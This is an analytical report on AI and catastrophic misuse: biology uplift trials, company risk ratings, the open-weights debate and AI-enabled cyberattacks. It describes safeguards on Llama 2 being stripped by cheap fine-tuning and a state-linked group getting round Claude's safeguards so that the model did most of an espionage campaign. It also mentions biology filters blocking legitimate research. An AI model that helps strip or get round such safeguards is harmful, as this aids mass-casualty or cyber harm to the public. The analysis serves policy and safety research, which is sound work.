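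Training in a different specialism may not be enough for someone to benefit from AI. In another small test from 2025, Kevin Esvelt of MIT asked graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of a biological hazard they had not studied. The group with AI did slightly but not significantly worse, partly because the AI's false statements misled them.

There is also some evidence from actual use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, all five cases that Anthropic described involved scientists. This doesn't prove that any of them intended to make a weapon, since the same research can have peaceful purposes. Five cases from one company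 are too few to establish who misuses AI most often, but they are a reason not to assume that the typical misuser would be a beginner.

Despite this, researchers have studied trained people least in the laboratory, where the evidence matters most. The published laboratory trials tested novices, while the trials of experts tested written work. This is partly because laboratory trials of experts are harder to run. METR pointed out that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established protocol. Research with possible military uses also needs closer supervision.

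### How the companies rated their models

Companies began treating their models as potentially dangerous well before Hong and colleagues published. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company put Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections in May 2025, partly because of trials in which people wrote weapons plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) says that each group in those trials had only eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for any of the six other companies it examined, although OpenAI and Meta had tested earlier models in this way.

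OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It rated the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, which triggered stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for this rating was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so, and described the rating as a precaution.

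The later laboratory results do not show that the two companies overreacted, because Hong's trial could not exclude a moderate benefit. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waited for a positive result would have released several more models before its safeguards were ready. The drawback of acting early was that the filters also blocked legitimate science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made the model block about 85% fewer biology requests. The model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Much of the remaining inconvenience therefore falls on virologists and toxicologists, who include some of the people best able to misuse the model.

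By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it has capabilities relevant to making weapons that already exist. The second, CB-2, is for novel weapons. The company's judgements that year left most of its best models between the two:

- In June Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but called its finding that the model fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.
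- In September Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that it shared several weaknesses with Claude Mythos 5.1, and that these limited its ability to replace scarce human expertise.
- In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

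These ratings do not measure progress consistently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company changed its threshold for novel weapons between the first judgement and the other two, so "below CB-2" may not have meant the same thing in November as in June. Anthropic also rates its own products and has an interest in selling them. However, it has limited who can use the strongest versions. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic offers that model only to vetted organisations, while the general public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology.

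The two thresholds also reflect a change in which attackers the companies worry about. OpenAI's "High" rating focused on novices, as did most of the 2023 proposals, while Anthropic's 2026 judgements depended on whether a model could substitute for rare experts and help attackers who already had money and staff.

### Biology as a target, and novices as the test

Developments since 2023 suggest that the proposals were right to focus on biology. Within two years, models went from giving doubtful help with written plans to outperforming most virologists on difficult questions in their own fields. Biologists with doctorates now write significantly better plans with AI than without it. Neither result proves that AI has made an attack likely, but both would be expected if the forecasts behind the proposals were broadly right.

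No trial has come close to confirming the strongest claims of 2023, such as the prediction by Soice and colleagues that chatbots would put pandemic agents within reach of untrained people. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) went further in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, calling current discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "fantastical" and arguing that nightmare scenarios were distorting policy. They have a point about how people use the trials, which measure capability but not intent. But low demand for biological weapons is only partly reassuring, because policymakers can't easily check whether it will stay low.

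Novices were a reasonable group to test first because they far outnumber trained biologists, so even a small rise in their success rate could matter. They are also easier to recruit, and harmless beginner's tasks are safer to supervise than advanced research. If novices with AI had done as well as forecasters expected, the case for urgent protections would have been very strong.

Novices' failure does not show that a model is safe. If trained people need less help, a model could become dangerous in their hands while novices were still failing at basic tasks, and a trial of novices alone would reveal the danger too late. A better programme would test biology graduates and specialists from neighbouring fields alongside beginners, using harmless tasks in a real laboratory. Cost need not prevent this. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one widely used set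 of written biology questions, and METR thought people able to run such trials well were scarcer than money. It proposed running the trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies rely on before each release.

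## Did the biological argument justify restricting open model weights?

The biological argument did not justify restricting the open-weight models of 2023, and most of the researchers who made it said they were worried about later models. They had good reasons to worry but almost no experimental evidence. The case is stronger in 2026 because open models now outscore experts on tests of practical virology, although nobody has shown that these models make an attack much easier to carry out. Many open-source developers fought the proposed restrictions, and they seem to have objected more to licensing and liability than to the biological argument.

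### Why misuse counts most against open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model or see what people do with it. Publishing the weights also lets more people get the model, alter it (including by removing its safeguards), and run it on their own computers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traced both the benefits and the risks of open weights to these five properties.

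The difference between open and closed models matters less for loss of control, because a closed model could also escape from its developer's servers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) left loss of control out of the risks listed in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. Policymakers in 2023 therefore had more reason to restrict open models in particular if they worried mainly about terrorists than if they worried mainly about loss of control.

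The difference between open and closed models is one of degree. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, which can also weaken safeguards, and the largest open models are hard to run. Beam, an open model that the American company Reflection released in November 2026, has 501 billion parameters, which take up about 250 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. But Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team needs to strip a model's safeguards only once. It can then publish the altered version for anyone to download.

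### Seventeen people and an altered model

In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues from MIT and the nonprofit SecureBio, some of whom had run the MIT classroom exercise, tried to show what this could mean for biology. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), they recruited 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to pose as bioterrorists. The participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, which the researchers chose because existing immunity would probably stop it from spreading today.

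Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open model that Meta had released that July. One was Meta's original, and the other was a version that outside developers had trained to ignore the safeguards. That extra training cost about $200, while training Llama 2 had cost several million dollars. Gopal and colleagues had also trained the altered version on virology papers for about $20 more, but reported that this made no appreciable difference.

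The researchers told participants to say openly that they intended to kill people. This was artificial, but the researchers wanted to imitate a future model with excellent safeguards, and Llama 2's safeguards were so weak that only blatant requests would reliably trigger them. Meta's version nearly always refused, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant got all the information they needed, although one came very close, and the model's false answers wasted a lot of the participants' time.

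Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of sufficiently capable future models would help more people acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that point. They proposed liability rather than a ban. Developers who released weights, or failed to prevent their theft, would be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set size, regardless of who caused it. Developers would also have to carry insurance, as nuclear power plant owners do.

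The experiment is good evidence that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, but poor evidence that the altered model made the virus easier to obtain, because no group worked with only the internet. Participants could search the web during the exercise, and the researchers acknowledged that public sources contained enough information to map out several routes.

### What 1a3orn found in the citations

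The following month, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) made this objection in *Propaganda or Science* as part of a wider attack on the evidence. 1a3orn set two conditions for any biological case against open models. The model must supply information that people can't easily get from textbooks, videos or search engines, and lacking that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. For example, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

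1a3orn then checked the citations on biological risk in an influential policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023). Some led to statements by Anthropic based on data that nobody outside the company could check. Another led to an overview whose author called it an open question whether chatbots teach dangerous biology better than search engines. The only experiment on whether chatbots help would-be attackers was the MIT classroom exercise, which also had no comparison group that used only the internet. Several other policy documents cited the same exercise, so the evidence looked much broader than it was.

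This criticism was largely right, but 1a3orn overreached in two places. First, 1a3orn described Seger and colleagues as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. Readers pointed to a footnote in which Seger and colleagues say that they do not claim existing models are too risky and make no prediction about the next generation. Second, 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded many of the organisations involved, may have wanted research that could reach only one conclusion. Funding is a good reason to check how a study was designed, but a missing comparison group is just as serious a flaw when the funder is neutral. Biosecurity researchers have since run controlled trials that could have supported either conclusion, and published results well short of what they expected.

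One of Gopal's co-authors replied to the criticism, conceding that an internet-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that without one it couldn't show that existing open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. The team had considered including such a group but decided against it. The co-author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a chatbot is useful mainly as a cheap expert tutor and not as a store of facts. The co-author also asked whether the sceptics would bet that AI would have almost no effect on ordinary biological research over the next three to ten years.

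That was a fair challenge. 1a3orn had argued that if open AI sped up cures for several cancers, even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, could be worth it. But a model good enough to transform cancer research would probably also help someone make a biological weapon, and a pandemic could kill millions. Still, an experiment in which 17 people questioned a 2023 model is weak evidence of what later models will do. The co-author accepted that the team could perhaps have made the argument without the experiment, but thought the argument would have been less clear to policymakers.

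### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues turned the demand for a comparison into a test with six steps. It measures marginal risk, meaning the danger that an open model adds beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. Anyone who claims that open models are dangerous should:

1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. describe the risk that already exists without open models;
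3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They judged that Gopal and colleagues had identified the threat clearly and partly covered existing defences, but had left out the other four steps. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. The test does not always favour openness, since they also found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

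There is more evidence on biology now than in 2023, and trained biologists and well-funded groups now look at least as worrying as an untrained person with a chatbot. The existing risk is low judged by the historical record, since biological attacks have been very rare and have killed few people, but a single pandemic could kill more people than all of those attacks combined.

DNA screening, an existing defence, works equally well whether the customer got advice from an open model, a closed model or a textbook, but the American screening requirement still covers only researchers with federal funding.

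The marginal risk of open models depends on what they are compared with. Compared with web search, the chatbots of 2023 gave little measurable help with planning an attack, while models from 2025 helped novices a great deal on written tests and at most modestly in the laboratory. Compared with closed models, open models added little risk in 2023, because users could often talk a closed model out of its refusals. The difference has grown since the leading companies put strict biology filters on their own models, because the developer of an open model cannot force anyone to use such filters. Better safeguards on closed models therefore raise the marginal risk of open ones, even if the open models do not change.

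Extending DNA screening to all customers would reduce the danger from every model, but it would not stop someone who already has access to a pathogen.

The biggest uncertainty is how many people would attempt a biological attack. The post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models able to significantly help amateurs would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed around 30 million people. The post puts that added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. A chance of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take a chance of about 0.33%, or deadlier pandemics. The post calls its estimate quite uncertain because it depends on the number of fairly competent bioterrorists. Nobody knows that number, and if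 it were ten times smaller, the expected deaths would fall roughly tenfold.

Even a precise estimate of marginal risk wouldn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test has no way to weigh risks against benefits. Open weights let outside scientists study how a model works and repeat each other's experiments. They also let a hospital use a model without sending patients' data to another company, and give more people a say in how AI behaves. In 2023 these benefits were real and nobody had demonstrated an added biological risk, so the case for restricting that year's open models was weak.

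### The case for limits, and the decision to wait

Seger and colleagues accepted much of this. They wrote that open release had brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI so far, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. But they argued that AI models differ from ordinary software. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders, because volunteers find bugs and the developers send out a fix. Flaws in a model are harder to find and repair, and nobody can make a malicious user install the repaired version.

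They therefore wanted developers to test what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and to consider alternatives to immediate release, such as giving researchers access first. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough, through tools such as liability law and licensing. The advice on testing was sound even without proof that existing models were dangerous, because a release can't be undone and testing is fairly cheap. The case for licensing was less complete, since they left the question of which models would be too risky to future standards.

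In his 2023 order, President Biden asked the US Department of Commerce for a report on open weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published it in July 2024. The NTIA also looked at marginal risk, and found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. It recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being, collect evidence about their risks, and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

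This was a reasonable reading of the studies available at the time, but the approach would work only if the government monitored the risks. Six months later President Trump revoked the order, which ended companies' duty to report their test results, one of the main sources of evidence.

### What did open-source developers object to?

Relations between safety researchers and open-source developers had soured well before the NTIA reported. On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories did not mention biology. They agreed that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and they called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm.

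In a statement for a Senate forum that November, Mozilla also supported binding rules that had openness as a core principle. The following March, Mozilla (2024) joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in asking the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over regulating the publication of open models.

The largest fight was over a California bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". The first listed was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others included major cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight.

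Open-source developers were most worried about altered copies. If someone fine-tuned a covered model for less than $10 million, the original developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent the altered model from causing critical harm. A $200 alteration like the one to Llama 2 would have been far below that limit. Developers could neither monitor nor recall downloaded copies, so it was unclear how they could meet this duty. An early version of the bill also seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. Wiener later limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control.

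Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would shackle open-source development and hurt universities. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Some of the alarm was premature, since the bill would not have covered even Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1, whose training used only about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

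These objections were mainly to the proposed remedies. Supporters of DNA screening appeal to the same biological danger, yet screening has unusually broad support, including from companies. If the biological argument itself had been the problem, screening should have provoked similar anger. The comparison is imperfect because screening places no burden on open-source developers, but that difference also suggests that they were reacting to the restrictions.

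Readers who replied to 1a3orn followed the same pattern. One supporter of open source expected AI to become useful for making biological weapons, as for most other things, but thought this was no more a reason to ban AI than to ban paper. Another reader complained that safety researchers did not clearly separate the risks of existing models from those of future ones, and that nobody could tell which future models they would allow people to release. Even a requirement to carry liability insurance could look like a ban. One critic argued that if the government had required it of open-source programmers in 1995, almost none of their software would exist. Under Gopal and colleagues' plan, a harmless model would cost nothing to insure, but a small developer might still have to pay for the evaluations to prove that it was harmless.

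Weak evidence made the hostility worse. Developers who faced heavy new duties had good reason to check the studies behind them, and the first ones they found had no comparison group. A handful of statements and online comments can't show how many people this alienated. But safety researchers could have avoided some of the hostility by first running better experiments and by saying plainly which models they wanted to restrict.

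### Open models in 2026

Open models have since become much better at biology. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* compares the scores of Beam, 12 other open models and human experts on four tests.

| Test | Subject | Expert comparison score | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
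| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text questions only) | Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

On the last test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons, all 13 models outscored experts who answered only questions in their own fields. As in earlier studies, high scores on written questions don't show that a model can guide someone through laboratory work. But the open models of 2026 are far more knowledgeable than the Llama 2 that Gopal and colleagues tested, as that group had predicted. Open models are also only about four months behind closed ones, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in *BioTIER* (2026), a study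 of how well models refuse dangerous biology requests.

Some developers now run the kind of test that Seger and colleagues asked for. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, describes how the company prepared its Inkling models for release. It ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations, and trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, to see what an attacker could get from them. These versions gave no more help with CBRN or cyber tasks than existing open models did. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its own servers, and finally as open weights.

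Thinking Machines and Reflection both justified release partly by comparing their models with open models already available to download. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already available. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", its term for a model that makes no material difference compared with similar open models, even though Beam came first on the pathogen test, ahead of the runner-up, GLM-5.2, at 60.7%.

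Over many releases, the same reasoning could allow open models of almost any capability. If each new model scored two points higher than the last, no developer would be adding much risk, but after ten releases the best open model would be 20 points better. Tse and colleagues warn about this build-up and recommend that developers periodically review the total. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with the internet alone, would also help.

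Any restriction would also need international support to have much effect. Models from Chinese companies led three of the four tests in Reflection's comparison, so a purely American rule would leave some of the most capable open models available to everyone.

### Could developers leave out the dangerous knowledge?

Filtering training data may offer a middle way between banning open release and accepting the risk. Developers would remove documents on the most dangerous biology before training, so the model would never learn their contents. Training a model to refuse only hides knowledge it still has, and attempts to erase that knowledge after training have so far worked badly. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which researchers undid leading erasure methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

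In 2023, 1a3orn argued that if training on virology papers really added as little as Gopal and colleagues reported, developers could safely release models that had never learned virology. That inference went too far, because Llama 2 already knew a good deal of virology and the extra training was very brief. Better evidence came in August 2025, when researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove dangerous biology texts. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such texts, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

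Those models had only 6.9 billion parameters, less than a seventieth as many as Beam, so the result may not hold for the most capable models. Thinking Machines calls filtering an open research question, since a model that reasons well might infer some of what was removed from its training data. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user pastes in. Developers of specialised biological models often rely on filtering too, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents could help people undo such safeguards.

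Filtering would still make misuse harder, since an attacker would have to know that material was missing and then find it. It would burden developers far less than a ban on release, although virologists would lose some of the help they now get from open models. Filtering is not yet standard practice. Reflection filtered sexual content and personal data out of Beam's training material, but put off filtering for particular harms until future models. Those filters would not affect the capable open models people have already downloaded.

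## Should cyberattacks have counted for more than biological weapons?

The 2023 proposals should have given cyberattacks more weight, but a biological attack was still the better example of a worst case. A pandemic could probably kill far more people than a cyberattack. But cyberattacks were already common in 2023 and required no laboratory, so AI was likely to change them sooner. In 2025 an AI model carried out most of a real espionage campaign, while the evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons still comes almost entirely from tests.

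### How the dangers differ

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very rare | Constant |
| Worst case | A pandemic that kills millions | Long failures of power, hospitals or banking, probably with far fewer deaths |
| Evidence about AI in 2023 | Probing by experts, and a classroom exercise with no comparison group | Models wrote useful code but were poor hackers |
| Physical skill | Laboratory work, with materials and equipment | Usually none |
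| Feedback to the attacker | Days or weeks for each experiment | Often seconds |
| Value of the same AI skills to defenders | Real but slow, through vaccines and treatments | Quick, because defenders can find and fix the same flaws |

The need for physical skill is probably the most important of these differences for AI. A chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure, but someone still has to carry it out, and the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues were no more likely to finish the core tasks with AI than without it. A cyberattack consists mostly of reading, writing and running code, and a model can do all three itself.

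Hackers also tend to learn from their mistakes faster than people making biological weapons. A hacker whose program fails usually sees the error at once and can try again for almost nothing. Someone growing cells may wait days to find out that the cells have died, and may never learn why. Quick feedback also makes it easier for developers to train AI models on hacking, because a computer can automatically check whether a model has broken into a practice system, while most laboratory work has no such check.

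Biological attacks are so rare that it is almost impossible to measure whether AI has changed how often they happen. Analysts have plenty of cyberattacks to study, although they often can't tell whether the attackers used AI.

### Why the authors of 2023 hedged on hacking

Anderljung and colleagues included catastrophic cyberattacks among their four example dangers but qualified this in a footnote. AI could already help people write and debug code, and the same skills could help them find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker into a system. Automating that search could do significant harm, they wrote, but it might ultimately help defence more than attack if defenders could find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers could find and exploit them.

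They were less cautious in their claims about biological and chemical weapons, writing that such capabilities were "starting to emerge". Both of their examples came from chemistry and show nothing about biology. In one, a drug-discovery system proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, but it was a narrow model of the kind that their definition of frontier AI excluded. In the other, researchers connected a language model to an automated laboratory and found that it would sometimes plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

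The argument in the footnote depends on an advantage defenders have in software. A developer can search its own code before anyone else sees it. Once the developer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, no attacker can exploit the flaw. If a developer used AI to find and fix all the serious flaws in a program before releasing it, attackers would have none left to find, however good their own AI was.

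A software patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing one shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can target anyone who is slow to update. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The NCSC also predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attackers and a large proportion that don't.

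Many attacks don't need a flaw in the code. A criminal can trick an employee into revealing a password and then log in. Anderljung and colleagues' hedge was therefore reasonable as a statement about finding flaws in the long run, but much less reassuring about fraud or the years in which defenders would still be catching up.

### What the UK's cyber agency expected in January 2024

In January 2024, shortly after the 2023 proposals, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The agency judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods.

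The NCSC expected the gains to be uneven. Less-skilled hackers would gain most in phishing and similar trickery, because AI removes the spelling and translation mistakes that often give a fraudulent message away. They would get no help with "lateral movement", spreading from one computer to others on the same network. States with money, data and expert staff were best placed to use AI for more advanced purposes, such as creating malicious software that evades detection. It thought such uses were unlikely before 2025.

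The NCSC stated its main assumption, that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during those two years. It also judged that attackers of every kind were already using AI to some extent. Nobody could have made a comparable statement about biological attackers at the time. The agency relied partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders could not check its judgement, but it had far more cases to learn from than any biosecurity researcher.

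In its May 2025 update, the NCSC expected the most significant change to come from AI that helps people find and exploit flaws. It still thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and that skilled hackers would need to stay involved. It warned that "technical surprise is likely".

### A worked example

The ranking can change with the question, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a biological disaster costing $10 trillion, and 100 serious cyberattacks costing $50 million each. Suppose also that AI multiplies the chance of the biological disaster by 1.4 and doubles the number of cyberattacks.

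| Invented figures, per year | Biological disaster | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without AI | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Effect of AI | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Expected cost with AI | $14 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost added by AI | $4 billion | $5 billion |

Biological threats are the larger danger both before and after AI, but AI adds more to the damage from cyberattacks. The totals are relevant to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing pandemics, while the increase from AI, shown in the last row, matters more when it writes rules about AI.

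That row depends heavily on the chance of a biological disaster, which is also the least known input. If the chance were 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000, AI would add $5 billion to the cost of each danger. At 1 in 200 it would add $20 billion to the biological cost, and at 1 in 10,000 only $0.4 billion. We can't tell from the historical record which figure is closest, since it contains no attack on this scale.

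The biological multiplier is also very uncertain. A figure of 1.4 is close to the benefit that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, but their 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI would reduce the expected biological cost by $2.6 billion, and at the high end it would add $16.2 billion. Even this range probably understates the uncertainty, because they measured performance on harmless laboratory tasks rather than the likelihood of carrying out an attack.

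Insurers, police and victims can count cyberattacks and estimate their cost. It is harder to estimate how much AI multiplies them, because that also depends on how defenders use AI. If defenders gained more than attackers, the multiplier could fall below one. The example also omits rare cyber disasters. A 1-in-500 yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack would have an expected cost of $2 billion a year, and AI would add another $2 billion if it doubled that chance.

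Policymakers would also need to know how much of each increase they could prevent. If rules for AI developers could stop half of the biological increase but only a tenth of the cyber increase, they would prevent $2 billion in biological losses and $0.5 billion in cyber losses, and biological weapons would again count for more.

### AI in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described what the company believed was the first large cyberattack that ran without much human involvement. According to Anthropic, a group that it confidently linked to the Chinese state got around Claude's safeguards and used the model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated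 that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign.

The case is good evidence that AI can do most of the work in an attack. It is weaker evidence that AI gives people skills they lack, because a state-backed group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations anyway. Anthropic wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially mount attacks of this kind, but no such group was involved here. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret. Outsiders must rely largely on Anthropic's account, since few others could see how the group used the model.

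The Bletchley talks on cyberattacks had apparently left out state-backed attackers like these, according to CSIS.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cyber tasks at the time. The company limited access through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a few major technology companies so they could secure their software first. The think tank IAPS calls this "differential access" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Glasswing was an attempt to meet the condition in Anderljung and colleagues' footnote by giving defenders a head start.

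In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it also took over an entire simulated company network, a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

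Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview was much better at both finding and exploiting flaws. The research institute Epoch AI examined these claims separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined the results of about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

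The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 notable organisations rose to about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so companies may have found more flaws simply because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

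The clearest improvement was therefore in exploiting flaws, the skill attackers need most. This skill has some value for defenders too, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real, so people spend less time investigating false alarms. Epoch AI nevertheless expected that if models like this became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

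Some companies reported large gains from using Mythos Preview for defence. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and similar models had taken under three weeks to do a year's worth of penetration testing, in which friendly hackers look for ways into a system. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

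Anderljung and colleagues had hoped for this kind of benefit. But both companies have security experts who can act on what a model finds, and smaller organisations without such staff may be much slower to fix their flaws.

### The 2026 order and its secret framework

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes Mythos as one of several reasons the Trump administration became more cautious about AI in 2026. Others were evidence of models getting around restrictions and a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

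On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

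Cyber capabilities alone determine which models the 2026 order covers. President Biden's 2023 definition also included capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to evading human control. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify under the 2026 order. This may matter little for general-purpose models, since the best of them tend to be good at both, but it leaves out specialised biological models.

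Some of what officials did next is public. The Treasury was supposed to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, where agencies and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports and setting priorities. Geller reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that experts thought the government had promised too much but believed the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

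The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warned that gathering sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems could attract attackers. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that by December members of Congress were questioning financial regulators about cybersecurity after a breach of a Treasury system. The breach makes the warning harder to dismiss, although it is not in itself evidence that the attackers used AI or reached the clearinghouse.

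It is much harder to check what happened to the testing framework. The White House met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft went to Washington to review it. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) called it the current draft, so it may not have been final. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

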